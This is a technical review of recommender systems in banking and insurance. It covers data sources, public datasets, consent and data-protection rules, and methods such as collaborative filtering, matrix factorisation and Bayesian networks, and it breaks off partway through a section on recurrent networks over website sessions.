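# Recommender systems in banking and insurance: methods, data and known failures

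## What a financial recommender does and why finance is a hard case

A recommender system is software that uses data about people and items to rank or select items for a particular person. Film and shopping sites made the idea familiar. When a viewer finishes a thriller, for example, a film site might suggest ten more films that people with a similar history watched. *A Comprehensive Review of Recommender Systems* (Raza, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 1979, when a program by Elaine Rich suggested books by sorting readers into stereotypes.

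An item is anything the software can suggest. In finance, items fall into three areas: everyday banking and credit (accounts, cards, loans), insurance, and investments such as funds and shares. The data are similar to a film service's but sparser. Raza and colleagues distinguish explicit feedback, such as a star rating, from implicit feedback, such as browsing. Few people rate a mortgage, so financial systems rely on implicit feedback, such as purchases, clicks and other behaviour that the designers treat as a sign of interest.

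### One recommendation from start to finish

PicPay, a Brazilian payments company with 30 million monthly active users, gives a fairly complete account of its recommender system in *Rethinking Financial Service Promotion With Hybrid Recommender Systems at PicPay* (Mendonça, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2023). A panel on the app's home screen offers each customer 15 items, from sending money to a friend to applying for a personal loan. Suppose the system is considering whether to show a customer the loan.

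The process starts with customer data. PicPay's models use 25 facts about each customer, including credit score, age, income, region, the phone's operating system, and how recently, how often and how much the customer spends. The next step is an eligibility check, which determines whether the provider would accept the customer for the product. PicPay's own experts write the conditions, and the company keeps the details secret. For a credit card, the conditions are based on the customer's credit profile and a risk analysis.

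Then a model scores the products that remain. PicPay trains a separate model for each product it promotes, using records of which customers took up the product at least once in a 90-day period. The app shows the loan only if the estimated probability reaches 4%. Few people take out a loan in any three months, so even a 4% threshold is selective. The team estimates that it shows the loan to 11.4% of customers and reaches 55% of those who would want one.

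Ranking orders the surviving items. PicPay puts promoted products first, which is a commercial choice. Other systems rank by score alone and can check eligibility after scoring. *Recommending Target Actions Outside Sessions in the Data-poor Insurance Domain* (Bruun, Lioma and Maistro, 2024) describes models for an insurer with 16 products, some of them add-ons to a basic policy. The software scores all 16, moves any add-on to the bottom if the customer lacks its basic policy, and recommends the top three.

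An item's position on the screen affects how often customers click it. PicPay customers see four items before having to swipe. When the company shuffled the order at random for 28,235 users over ten days, the first four positions drew up to five times as many clicks as the later ones. A recommender can also show its suggestions to staff instead of customers. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, according to Randazzo (2023), when a customer walks into a branch, the software suggests a "next best conversation" for the employee to have with them.

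The customer then taps, applies, or does nothing, and the response becomes training data for the next version of the model. iTnews' *CBA plugs ATM fleet into customer service 'brain'* describes this stage at Commonwealth Bank, where data scientists work out which conversations succeed and "retire" or adjust others. Customers can respond only to offers they were shown, so each new model trains partly on behaviour that the previous one shaped, which engineers call a feedback loop.

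### Who runs these systems, and how common they are

PicPay and Commonwealth Bank recommend their own products, while a comparison site such as Credit Karma in the United States recommends other companies' products. Advisers use recommenders as well. Chirkina and Jeroense present one for relationship managers, each of whom looks after 50 to 200 clients and knows little about other managers' clients. The software finds similar clients across the whole customer base and proposes the products those clients are most likely to accept. The newest recommenders are chatbots. *Conv-FinRe* (2026), a test of stock recommendation in conversation, notes that advisers built on language models can ask an investor about preferences over several turns, whereas older systems had to infer them from records.

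The number of firms using any of this is harder to establish. In the 2016 literature review *Recommender Systems meet Finance*, Zibriczky found banks keen on the idea, but every published banking system seemed to be a concept that had not reached production. Bonde and Bichanga (2025) reviewed 52 papers in *Challenges of recommender systems in finance and banking*. They state that recommenders are "not currently widely used" in the industry, but this is the premise of their review, and they did not measure adoption or survey any banks.

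The review also counts how often particular concerns appear in its 52 papers. About 34% stress the need for varied data, 27% transparency, ethics and privacy, 21% fraud detection, 18% cold start (the lack of past data on a new customer or product) and 16% personalisation. Caution about these shares is fair because fraud detection is not a recommendation problem, and the review's own classification lists two papers under transparency, ethics and privacy, whereas 27% of 52 would be 14.

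The evidence also fits poorly with the claim of low take-up. One of the papers Bonde and Bichanga classify is the PicPay study, which describes a system in daily use. Commonwealth Bank (CommBank, 2026) dates its Customer Engagement Engine from 2015, a year before Zibriczky's review found only concepts. Randazzo reports that the engine makes 35 million decisions a day using 450 models, though these decisions probably include service messages as well as product offers. NAB, another large Australian bank, has a similar engine that combines machine learning with business rules to pick the "next best action". Bonde and Bichanga included only peer-reviewed work, so their search excluded company accounts like these. However, the insurer that Bruun and colleagues studied had no recommender on its website between October 2018 and September 2020. Some large banks use recommenders at scale, but neither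 review gives a count for the rest of the industry.

### Recommending is not underwriting

A financial recommender only chooses which products to show a customer, usually by predicting which ones the customer will take up. It is easily confused with several other calculations that firms run on the same customer. Credit scoring estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Underwriting decides whether the lender or insurer accepts an applicant, and on what terms. Pricing sets the interest rate or premium.

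The FTC (2022), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Credit Karma told people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards and other products from outside lenders. For many of these offers, lenders turned down almost a third of applicants. Besides wasting these people's time, applying triggered a "hard inquiry" on their credit reports, which in many instances lowered their credit scores and made other products harder to get, according to the agency's press release (FTC, 2022). The proposed settlement required Credit Karma to pay $3 million and to stop misrepresenting people's chances of approval.

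The calculations are linked. PicPay uses the credit score both in the experts' conditions and as an input to the model that predicts interest. But a high score from the recommender doesn't guarantee acceptance, and acceptance doesn't show that the customer needs the product.

### What sets finance apart

The most obvious difference is that finance has few products and few purchases. *Learning Recommendations from User Actions in the Item-poor Insurance Domain* (Bruun, Maistro and Lioma, 2022) compares an insurer's 16 items with the 29,000 in a standard shopping dataset and the 91,000 in a music one. The insurer's customers averaged 1.2 purchases each over two years, and the average would be lower if the dataset included people who bought nothing. About three-quarters preferred to buy over the phone, so the website's records don't include those purchases.

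Infrequent purchases make cold start worse. A film service learns a lot about a new subscriber in a weekend, but a bank may wait years for a customer's second purchase. Zibriczky adds that people are reluctant to share financial data, so even a long-standing customer's record has many gaps.

Financial contracts last a long time, and customers' needs change while they run. Someone who has just insured a house has no reason to buy house insurance again soon, but a marriage, a child or a new job changes what they need. Zibriczky judged insurance preferences more stable than loan preferences, while Bruun and colleagues built their model around the fact that insurance needs change with life events. Both can be right if needs stay the same for years and then change suddenly. That pattern is difficult for a model that averages over a customer's whole history.

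Eligibility rules narrow the choice further. A viewer can usually watch a recommended film, but a lender may refuse a customer who applies for a recommended loan, and an insurance add-on is useless without the basic policy.

Financial recommendations are hard to evaluate because their results arrive late and depend on luck. A viewer knows within an hour whether a film was a good suggestion, but it may take thirty years to find out whether a pension fund was. Even a good choice can lose money when markets fall. Zibriczky also notes that judging a financial product takes expert knowledge, which most customers lack.

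Investments bring a separate difficulty, since shares are plentiful and people trade them often. A recommendation to buy or sell can become wrong within days, so a recommender has to account for both the action and its timing. *A Systematic Literature Review of Financial Product Recommendation Systems* (2025), which covers 65 publications, expresses this in notation. An ordinary recommender estimates P(u, s), the probability that user u will take item s. A financial one has to estimate P(u, s, d, a), the probability that user u will perform action a, buying or selling, on product s on day d.

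The table gives Zibriczky's own characterisation of each area. These are a reviewer's judgements and not measurements.

| Area | Turnover of products | How customers reveal preferences | Stability of preferences | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online banking | Low | Explicitly, through the interface | Unstable; depends on the current goal | High |
| Loans | Low, higher in microfinance | Explicitly, in rare transactions | Unstable; follows personal finances | High |
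| Insurance | Low | Indirectly, with little data | More stable than for loans | Lower than for loans |
| Shares | Low | Implicitly, through many trades | Unstable; follows news and the economy | Very high |
| Portfolios | Low for the assets inside them | Explicitly, if the interface asks | Steadier than for single shares | High |

When financial firms recommend products, they also have legal duties that film services don't. In the European Union, for example, a firm that gives personal investment advice must check that the product suits the client.

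### The families of methods

Collaborative filtering predicts what a customer will want based on what customers with similar holdings own. Content-based filtering finds items with descriptions similar to those of items the customer chose before. Demographic models predict purchases from attributes such as age, income and household. Session-based models use a customer's recent clicks on the provider's website. Knowledge-based recommenders select products using rules or constraints that experts have written. Case-based systems reuse solutions that worked for earlier customers in similar situations. Hybrid recommenders combine two or more methods. Language-model assistants are chatbots built on large language models that answer questions and may name products.

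Zibriczky favoured knowledge-based and case-based methods for finance, mainly because they can handle complicated requirements and a person can explain their output. However, people have to write the rules and keep them up to date. *Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations* (2025) criticises rule-based systems for adapting poorly when markets shift. That paper is about choosing investments, where the facts change daily. The objection is weaker for a home insurance policy whose terms are fixed for a year.

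### Counting hits

To compare methods, researchers usually hide some past purchases from the model and check whether its list would have contained them. The commonest score in the insurance work is the hit rate at 3, or HR@3: the share of test cases in which an item the customer bought is among the top three recommended. For example:

- Ana's list is car, home, travel. She bought travel insurance: a hit.
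- Ben's list is car, home, travel. He bought accident insurance: a miss.
- Carla's list is home, accident, car. She bought home insurance: a hit.

Two hits in three cases give an HR@3 of 0.67. The score ignores position within the top three, so Ana's hit in third place counts as much as Carla's in first. The customers in the insurance test never saw the lists, so a hit there means that the model's ranking matched a purchase the person made without it.

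Bruun and colleagues chose a list length of three because the insurer's website would show at most three suggestions, and because a longer list makes every method look good when there are only 16 products. A random list of ten would contain any given product 62.5% of the time.

Three random picks from 16 products should include a given product about 19% of the time, but random recommendation scored 0.32 in the test. This is probably because the eligibility filter removes some wrong answers and some customers bought several items at once. Recommending the best-selling products to everyone, with the same filter, included a purchased product 62% of the time. That method uses nothing about the customer except which add-ons they can buy, so a model with access to personal data has to beat 62% to show that the data improve the recommendations.

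## The data these systems learn from

Banks and insurers know a great deal about their customers. *Modelling customer lifetime-value in the retail banking industry* (2023) describes a dataset that combines more than 30 of one bank's internal systems and covers about 21 million customer accounts between 2018 and 2021. It includes balances, product holdings, complaints, the pages customers opened in the mobile app and the average house price in each customer's area. The raw data had over 400 billion rows. The researchers used the dataset to estimate each customer's value to the bank, but a recommender can draw on the same systems. However, probably only a tiny share of the rows show a customer choosing a product, which is the data a recommender needs most.

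### Three public datasets

Firms seldom publish customer data, so much of the research rests on a few releases.

The insurance data from Bruun and colleagues cover October 2018 to September 2020 and contain 44,434 users, 16 items, 53,757 purchases and 117,163 website sessions. Each session is a list of actions, and each action records the section of the website, the object, and what the customer did with it (for example, "personal account, employment, change"). The release also lists everything each customer has bought from the insurer.

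*FAR-Trans* (Sanz-Cruzado, Droukas and McCreadie, 2024) is a dataset of investment transactions. It contains 388,049 purchases and sales that 29,090 customers made through a large European financial institution between January 2018 and November 2022, along with daily prices for 806 shares, bonds and funds available to Greek investors. Customers made 13 transactions on average, but more than half made three or fewer. About 650 customers (2%) made over 100 each, which adds up to at least a sixth of all transactions.

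The third dataset comes from the Spanish bank Santander, which ran a public contest on the data science site Kaggle in 2016. It has monthly snapshots of nearly a million customers from January 2015 to May 2016, showing which of 24 products each customer held. Contestants had to predict which products each customer would add in June 2016. According to the runner-up's account, *Second place in the Santander product Recommendation Kaggle competition*, only about 3.5% of the 929,615 customers in the test added anything.

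Santander's "products" include payroll, direct debits and taxes alongside mortgages and funds, according to the column list in *Santander Product Recommendation* (2017), another contestant's write-up. A payroll entry that changes from no to yes may mean only that the customer's employer has started paying a salary into the account. The runner-up found that the payroll entry never changed to yes unless a related pensions entry was already yes or changed to yes in the same month, so the two columns partly describe the same event. Charlier (2019), in *From Persistent Homology to Reinforcement Learning with Applications for Retail Banking*, mistakes the monthly entries for transactions, though a "yes" under savings account shows only that the customer has one.

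### How full the tables are

Researchers usually arrange purchases in a table with a row for each customer and a column for each item, and mark the cells where the customer bought the item. The share of marked cells is:

purchases ÷ (customers × items)

In the insurance data, the share of filled cells is 53,757 ÷ (44,434 × 16), or about 7.6%. This figure is approximate because a customer who insures a second car adds a purchase without filling a new cell, and one purchase can include several products. FAR-Trans has 89,884 distinct pairs of a customer and an asset they bought. Customers traded only 321 of the 806 assets, so the share is 89,884 ÷ (29,090 × 321), or about 1%. Counting all 806 assets would lower it to 0.4%.

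Figures in *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023) show that film tables are about as sparse as these, or sparser. The last column of the table below gives the reason film recommenders do well anyway.

| Dataset | Customers | Items | Events | Cells filled | Events per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, 2018–20 | 44,434 | 16 | 53,757 purchases | 7.6% | 1.2 |
| FAR-Trans, traded assets | 29,090 | 321 | 89,884 distinct purchases | 1.0% | 3.1 |
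| MovieLens 20M (films) | 138,000 | 27,300 | 20 million ratings | 0.5% | 145 |
| Netflix Prize (films) | 480,000 | 17,800 | 100 million ratings | 1.2% | 208 |

The main shortage in the insurance data is of purchases per customer. Every customer bought at least once, but there are only 9,323 purchases beyond customers' first ones, so at least 79% of customers made exactly one purchase in two years. If researchers hide that purchase to test a model, they have no other purchase by that customer from those two years to predict it from. Hiding ten of a Netflix viewer's ratings would still leave nearly 200 on average.

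*Dataset and Models for Item Recommendation Using Multi-Modal User Interactions* (Bruun, Balog and Maistro, 2024), a later release from the same group, contains a year of insurance data from 2022–23, with 51,877 customers, 24 items and 62,401 purchases. The share of filled cells in the customer-item table is 5.0%, a third lower than in the older data, because the table has more items. The average number of purchases per customer did not change, at 1.2.

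In June 2015, 631,957 Santander customers added 41,746 products, or one for every 15 customers. At that rate, the average customer would add less than one product a year, and some of the additions were products the customer had previously dropped. Santander's recommendation contest gave a score of zero for any customer who added nothing, so even a perfect entry would have scored only about 0.035 out of 1.

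### What a blank cell means

A filled cell has a fairly clear meaning, but a blank one could mean several things. Suppose a customer has only a current account with a bank. In the bank's table, her mortgage cell is blank because she rents. Her pension cell is blank because nobody at the bank ever mentioned pensions, her credit card cell because the bank turned her down, and her home insurance cell because she has a policy with another company. Of these four products, the mortgage is the only one she doesn't want.

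In its description of the contest, Santander says that a small number of customers received many recommendations while many others rarely saw any, so the "never offered" case is common. In the insurance data, eligibility rules for add-ons produce some of the blanks. An earlier algorithm can't have caused any, because the insurer's website had no recommender then, but phone agents may have mentioned some products more than others.

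A blank can also mean that the customer bought the product before the records begin. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues found customers selling assets that they had apparently never bought. To make the accounts balance, they added a purchase at the earliest date with a price, usually 2 January 2018. This creates an artificial burst of buying in January 2018. It also misses customers who bought an asset before the records begin and kept it, because only a sale reveals the missing purchase.

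Most training methods ignore these differences. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues also code every blank as "not interested", and blanks fill 99% of the cells in their table even after assets that nobody traded are left out. A model trained this way learns to treat customers who were never offered a pension as if they don't want one. It is then less likely to recommend pensions to similar customers, which can start a feedback loop.

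Some blanks in the data are easy to explain. A bank can log which products it showed to each customer and mark those for which the customer is ineligible. Products held at other firms are harder to identify, since the bank has to ask the customer or get data from elsewhere.

### Sessions, calls and account transactions

There is more data on website behaviour than on purchases. The insurance customers performed about 28 actions each on the website, 63% of them in the personal account section and only a fifth on the pages that sell insurance. Actions outside the sales pages can still be useful, because a customer who enters a new job, raises the annual mileage on a car policy or looks up what happens to their cover when they move house may soon need different insurance.

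The session data have two weaknesses. Bruun and colleagues collected only sessions that came before a purchase, so a model can learn from them which product a buyer will pick but not whether a visitor will buy anything. They also discarded older visits when more than ten days passed before the next one. They estimated this cut-off from the gaps between visits, and it seems reasonable, but it can remove the early visits of a customer who thinks about life insurance for a month.

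Phone calls leave a larger gap, because most customers in the older data bought by phone and the website data don't include what they told the agent. The 2022–23 release adds transcripts of 25,515 calls. Before buying, 87% of its customers had used the website and 32% had called, but only 19% had done both. Methods that combine two types of data often need both for every customer. One workaround is to generate the missing data, but as Bruun and colleagues point out, this means inventing a phone call that never took place. It also discards any information that the customer's choice of channel might provide.

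Account transactions provide the most data. *COFINFAD* (Ceballos and Trejos Rojas, 2025) contains a year of records from a Colombian fintech company, with 3,159,157 transactions by 48,723 customers, or about 65 each. Such records can show a salary, the rent, or a premium paid to a rival insurer, which would resolve one of the ambiguous blanks above.

Spending is weak evidence of which financial products someone wants. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues mention a 2022 system by Kubota and others that used card payments and phone app usage to find companies a customer already dealt with, and recommended those companies' shares. Buying coffee from a chain every morning shows that someone likes the coffee, but not that the chain's shares are a good investment or that the customer can afford to lose money on them.

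Summarising transactions also loses information. The study that combined the 30 bank systems turned monthly figures into annual ones, which smooths out seasonal variation and shrinks the data. A salary that stopped in June can then produce the same annual total as one that was low all year. Timing mattered a lot in the Santander contest, where the runner-up found June 2015 by far the best guide to June 2016 and attributed this to the Spanish tax year.

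### Demographic attributes and risk questionnaires

Age, income and family status are available even for a customer who has bought nothing, which makes them attractive for cold start. However, they are often less specific to the individual than they appear. The demographic attributes in the 2018–20 insurance data are averages for the customer's area, so neighbours are recorded with the same age, income and number of children. An area average can also act as a proxy for ethnicity or another protected trait, which is a fairness problem.

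Santander's data include incomes for individual customers, but each customer's figure stayed the same throughout the 17 months, so the runner-up in the bank's Kaggle competition could not study how a change in income affects purchases. About 30% of customers had exactly the same income as another customer, often in small groups that the runner-up took to be households. Where income was missing, the runner-up filled in the median for the province, which gave those customers an area figure instead of their own income.

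Investment firms can also ask customers directly. The bank that supplied the FAR-Trans data gives anyone interested in investing a 25-question survey, as part of its duties under the EU's investment rules, MiFID II. It uses the answers to assign each customer a conservative, income, balanced or aggressive risk profile. Unlike the rest of the data, these answers reflect what customers say they want, including the losses they would accept.

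About a quarter of the customers (7,141 of 29,090) have a risk profile without having answered the questionnaire. A regression on completed questionnaires identifies the most important questions, and the bank's other data, such as estimated yearly salary, supply approximate answers to them. This is a sensible way to fill a gap in a research dataset, but it becomes a problem if a recommender treats the estimates as the customers' own statements. A model could then seem to show that people on lower salaries prefer low risk when it has only recovered the formula that produced the profiles.

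### Prices

Prices describe the products and not the customer. They are plentiful (FAR-Trans has 703,303) but need a lot of cleaning. When a company splits each share into two, the price halves overnight although no investor has lost anything. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues therefore looked up stock splits and adjusted the earlier prices.

FAR-Trans leaves out every asset whose closing price was ever zero and every asset with a gap of more than ten days in its prices. Many of these zeros and gaps were probably data errors, but some could come from companies that failed or whose shares stopped trading, and leaving those out would make investing look safer than it was. The remaining assets gained 37% on average over the whole period, and 54% of them made a profit, so a model trained on these prices may overestimate returns.

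### Borrowing data from another business

A firm that knows little about a customer's financial choices may still know a lot about their shopping. Cross-domain recommendation uses behaviour in one business to predict choices in another. The Chinese insurer Ping An had good reason to try this. Its Jinguanjia app sells groceries, clothes and skincare as well as insurance, but nearly 90% of its more than 100 million registered users had never bought insurance there.

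Bi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *DCDIR*, built a system to recommend insurance to these customers. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network reads the sequence of a customer's shopping purchases and turns it into a list of numbers, u_s.
2. A separate model produces a second list, u_t, from the customer's insurance purchases and a map of how insurance products relate to one another.
3. For customers who have done both, the system learns a function f that makes f(u_s) as close as possible to u_t.
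4. For a shopper with no insurance, the system calculates f(u_s), uses it in place of the missing u_t, and scores each insurance product.

To test DCDIR, the researchers hid the insurance records of some customers who had bought insurance and measured Recall@3, which works like HR@3 here. With only 10% of the remaining shared customers available for training, DCDIR scored 0.252, while the best earlier cross-domain method scored 0.118.

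The same team's next system, HCDIR, adds Ping An's sales agents. Each registered customer has one, and Bi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *A Heterogeneous Information Network based Cross Domain Insurance Recommendation System*, link customers, agents, products and product features such as price and age limits in a single network. They also removed parts of the data to see what each contributed, again with 10% of the shared customers:

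| Data used by HCDIR | Recall@3 |
|---|---|
| Shopping and insurance purchases only | 0.096 |
| Everything except agents | 0.229 |
| Everything except product features | 0.251 |
| Everything | 0.400 |

Shopping and insurance purchases alone (the first row) were barely better than chance, since three random picks from the 42 insurance products would include a given product about 7% of the time. Most of the gain came from adding the agents and the product features. This fits the team's remark that Ping An had already tried using shopping data "to little avail".

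It is hard to tell why knowing a customer's agent helps the model. Among the 5% of agents who talked to customers most, about 5% of consultations led to an online purchase, compared with only 1% among the top 15%. The agent's identity may therefore help because some agents are more persuasive or concentrate on particular policies, rather than because it reveals what the customer needs.

Ping An also tested HCDIR on 450,000 app users without insurance, split into three equal groups. After three months, the group that received recommendations from HCDIR had a purchase rate 23% higher than the group that received them from the company's existing model, and paid 26% more in premiums. Without the agent data, the gains were 18% and 15%. This is good evidence that the system sells more insurance. However, the team reports only relative gains, so the number of extra policies is unknown, and they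 didn't check whether the policies suited the buyers.

Businesses that share data are more alike when all of them are financial. *Neural Node Matching for Multi-Target Cross Domain Recommendation* (2023) describes a system that learned jointly from the loan, fund and account customers of MYbank, an online bank in the Ant Group. In a two-week live test, conversion (the share of recommendations that lead the customer to take the product) was higher than with rival models, by 6.8% for loans, 4.7% for funds and 6.6% for accounts.

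### Data from other firms, and the limits of consent

Open banking lets customers share their account data with another firm through a secure connection. It is useful to recommenders mainly because it shows some of what a customer holds elsewhere. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the customer has to give explicit consent, and a firm that provides an account information service may use the data only for the service the customer asked for. Someone who connects an account to a budgeting app, for example, hasn't agreed to loan offers based on their overdraft. Charlier was therefore wrong to write in 2019 that PSD2 lets any bank consult the financial information of other banks' clients "without limitation". PSD2 also covers only payment accounts, which excludes pensions and most investments.

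EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a replacement for PSD2 in November 2025, but PSD2's limits apply until the new rules take effect. US rules are less settled. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would stop firms from using shared account data for targeted advertising or for cross-selling other products, unless the customer asked for that as a service. The bureau reopened the rule in 2025, before any bank had to comply.

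The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits how firms use their own data. They must collect personal data for specific purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new use is compatible depends partly on how closely it relates to the original one, how sensitive the data are and what the customer could reasonably expect. A bank that uses a customer's current account data to suggest a savings account has a fairly strong case, and it may be able to rely on its legitimate interests instead of consent. Using records of grocery purchases to sell health insurance is much harder to justify. In either case, customers can object to direct marketing and the profiling related to it, and the firm must then stop.

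Health data have stricter protection and usually require explicit consent, and shopping records can count as health data. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies count, even if the medicines don't need a prescription. The ruling matters for systems like Ping An's because most goods in its app are health products, according to Bi and colleagues. They suggest that shoppers who buy these products may care more about their health and so be more willing to buy insurance.

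The researchers don't discuss whether the shoppers agreed to this use of their purchases. Their data are from 2018 and 2019, before China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. The law requires firms that rely on consent to ask again when the purpose changes, and to get separate consent for sensitive data, which include health information and financial accounts. Firms must also let customers refuse automated marketing or choose a version that ignores their personal characteristics.

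Consent rules also affect the quality of the data. Customers who agree to share may differ from those who refuse, so a model trained on the first group may work badly for the second. A bank that respects a customer's refusal of marketing also makes that customer fewer offers, which leaves more blank cells. Coding those blanks as "not interested" wrongly treats a refusal of marketing as a lack of interest in the products. Banks can avoid this error because they already record marketing permissions, which the lifetime-value dataset includes.

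## Predicting the next purchase from similar customers and recent behaviour

A bank can predict which products a customer might buy next by looking at what similar customers hold. Collaborative filtering does this using holdings alone. Demographic models use the customer's circumstances, and session-based models use recent visits to the provider's website. Bruun and colleagues tested all three on the same insurance purchases, so their results show roughly how useful each kind of information is.

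### Customers with similar holdings

Neighbourhood collaborative filtering gives a product a high score if similar customers hold it. It needs a measure of similarity, and a common choice is the cosine. For customers a and b, who either hold a product or don't, it is:

cosine(a, b) = products that both hold ÷ √(products a holds × products b holds)

The result runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical holdings). Suppose a bank has three customers:

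| Customer | Account | Card | Home insurance | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes | |
| Ben | yes | yes | | |
| Cem | yes | | | yes |

Ann and Ben share two products, so their similarity is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or 0.82. Cem and Ben share only the account, so theirs is 1 ÷ √(2 × 2), or 0.50. The software scores each product Ben lacks by his similarity to the customer who holds it. Ann's home insurance gets 0.82 and Cem's loan gets 0.50, so home insurance comes first. With more customers, the software adds up the scores from the 30 or so most similar ones, so a product that many of them hold ranks higher.

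The loan's score of 0.50 is too high because the only product Ben and Cem have in common is an account, which every customer of the bank has. If the bank leaves the account out, Ann's similarity to Ben becomes 1 ÷ √(2 × 1), or 0.71, Cem's becomes 0, and the loan drops off Ben's list.

Designers often prefer a gentler version of this correction that weights each product by its rarity. One common weight is log(N ÷ n), where N is the number of customers and n the number who hold the product. The account gets a weight of 0, the card 0.41, and home insurance and the loan 1.10 each. Ann's similarity to Ben falls to 0.35, because the card they share is common and the home insurance they don't share is rare.

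The same table can also be used to compare products, column by column. Home insurance and the card have one holder in common and a cosine of 0.71, while home insurance and the account have a cosine of 0.58. Ben holds both the card and the account, so home insurance scores the sum, about 1.3, for him. The loan resembles only the account and scores about 0.6. This version suits a bank well because a table comparing 20 products with each other stays tiny even with millions of customers.

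Both versions fail when a row or column is empty. A new customer who has only the account is equally similar to everyone else who has only the account, and has no neighbours if the bank ignores the account. Nobody holds a product that the bank launched yesterday, so neither version can recommend it. Both versions also miss changes in a customer's life. Ben's row is the same the day after his daughter is born as the day before, even though he may now need life insurance.

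### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation replaces each customer's row of holdings with a few numbers, and does the same for each product's column. To score a product for a customer, the software multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

score(u, i) = p₁(u) × q₁(i) + p₂(u) × q₂(i) + … + pₖ(u) × qₖ(i)

Here p(u) are the numbers for customer u, q(i) are the numbers for item i, and k is how many numbers (usually called factors) the designer allows for each. The software chooses the numbers so that the scores come as close as possible to the actual table, where a purchase counts as 1 and a blank as 0. In the simplest version, it minimises the sum of the squared differences over all the cells. Nobody decides in advance what a factor means. One might turn out to be high for customers with children and for the products that parents buy.

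With a single factor, the toy bank's table gives these numbers:

| Customer | p | Item | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.51 | Account | 2.38 |
| Ben | 0.41 | Card | 1.81 |
| Cem | 0.29 | Home insurance | 1.00 |
| | | Loan | 0.57 |

Ben's score is 0.41 × 1.00 = 0.41 for home insurance and 0.41 × 0.57 = 0.23 for the loan. For Cem the card comes first, at 0.52. A single factor only scales the same list of scores up or down, so every customer gets the order account, card, home insurance, loan. The recommendations differ only because the bank skips what each customer already has. The order itself can vary between customers only if there are two or more factors.

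One factor also worked best in the insurance data, where Bruun and colleagues tried different numbers of factors in singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard form of matrix factorisation. The rows probably contained too few purchases to support a second number per customer. With only one factor, the SVD model is close to a bestseller list. It scored a little higher than the actual bestseller list, which may be partly because it takes account of what customers own. The team gave repeat purchases, such as a second car policy, their own columns because matrix factorisation can't recommend the same item twice.

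The method has the same cold start problem as the neighbourhood version, since an empty row or column produces a score of zero. It also treats every blank as a refusal during training.

### Demographic models and the system at American Family Insurance

Demographic models can make a recommendation for a customer with no recorded products, provided the firm knows something about the person. Bruun and colleagues describe several earlier designs. One grouped customers by demographics and looked for products often bought together within each group. Another kept the neighbourhood method but calculated similarity from demographics such as age and income instead of the products customers held. Their own demographic model is a small neural network that uses area averages for age, employment, income, residence, marital status, children and education, plus a count of each policy the customer already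 has.

The best-documented insurance system of this kind uses a Bayesian network. Qazi, Tollas and colleagues built it at American Family Insurance in the United States and describe it in *Designing and deploying insurance recommender systems using machine learning* (2020). They chose this method because insurers sell few products and often have gaps in their customer records.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable, such as home ownership or a type of policy, has arrows from the variables that directly affect it (its "parents"). Each variable also has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete customer record:

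P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

In a made-up example, 60% of customers own their home, and 20% of owners but only 5% of renters have an umbrella policy, which covers liability claims above the limits of a customer's car and home policies. For a customer whose home ownership is unknown, the network averages over both possibilities, giving a probability of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14 that the customer has an umbrella policy.

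Other facts can improve this estimate. Suppose half of the owners and a fifth of the renters insure two cars, and this customer insures two. The probability that she owns her home then rises from 0.60 to 0.79, and the probability for the umbrella policy rises to 0.17. Many other methods cannot produce a score until someone fills in the missing value.

The system at American Family passes its suggestions to insurance agents, who can raise them with customers. According to *Hey InsureBot, what do I need to buy to protect myself?* (Advanced Science News, 2020), which Qazi and colleagues wrote themselves, the network also trains and runs faster than the alternatives. The article has no figures on what the agents sold or whether customers ended up better covered.

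The team's stated goal is to make sure that customers have adequate cover. Its method is to recommend what similar people with similar policies have, which achieves that goal only if those people already have adequate cover. If most young renters have no insurance for their belongings, the network will give that policy a low probability for the next young renter, and the agent may never mention it.

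Qazi and colleagues built a separate neural network for people who aren't customers yet. It relies only on marketing data from outside the company, and they trained it on existing customers. They suggest it could recommend insurance to almost every household in the country. That seems optimistic, because households that chose another insurer, or none, may differ from American Family's customers in ways the marketing data don't capture.

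Bruun and colleagues object to demographic models in general because these models assume that preferences change in the same way for everyone in a group. Two 45-year-olds on the same street with the same income get the same recommendations even if one has just started a business. When the actuarial consultancy Milliman analysed a life insurer's data, its recommender sorted customers into segments that barely differed in education and occupation but bought very different products. Sorting by demographics alone would have missed these segments. Consultancies sell this kind of analysis, so the finding is weaker evidence than an independent test.

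One remedy is to combine demographics with holdings. Pestana's *Collaborative-Demographic Hybrid for Financial Product Recommendation* does this for a Portuguese bank's corporate clients, to help account managers decide what to offer. The best model, a neural network, reached an F1 score of 83% in cross-validation. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted purchases that happened) and recall (the share of actual purchases that the model predicted). This score can't be compared with the hit rates in the insurance study, which come from a different task and a different kind of customer.

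More recently, *Agentic-Priors* (2026) proposes replacing the demographic model with a language model. The prompt gives a short customer profile, such as a 50-year-old man who earns about $40,000 a year, and states that no past choices are available. The language model then rates features of a credit card, such as a high credit line or an unfamiliar bank from another region, from −100 to +100 for that customer. This needs no purchase data, which makes it attractive for new customers. However, the objection about uniform groups still applies, because every man with the same age and income should get about the same ratings.

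### Recurrent networks over website sessions

Website sessions can show a change in someone's life before their purchases do. Most earlier session-based models came from online shopping and predict the next item a visitor will click on during the same visit. Insurance customers often browse over several visits and then buy by phone, so the purchase isn't part of any session. Bruun and colleagues therefore adapted a shopping model called GRU4REC to use several past visits to predict which policies the customer would buy afterwards.

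Their model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. The summary, or hidden state, is a list of numbers. In the version that the team calls Cross-sessions Encode, it works as follows:

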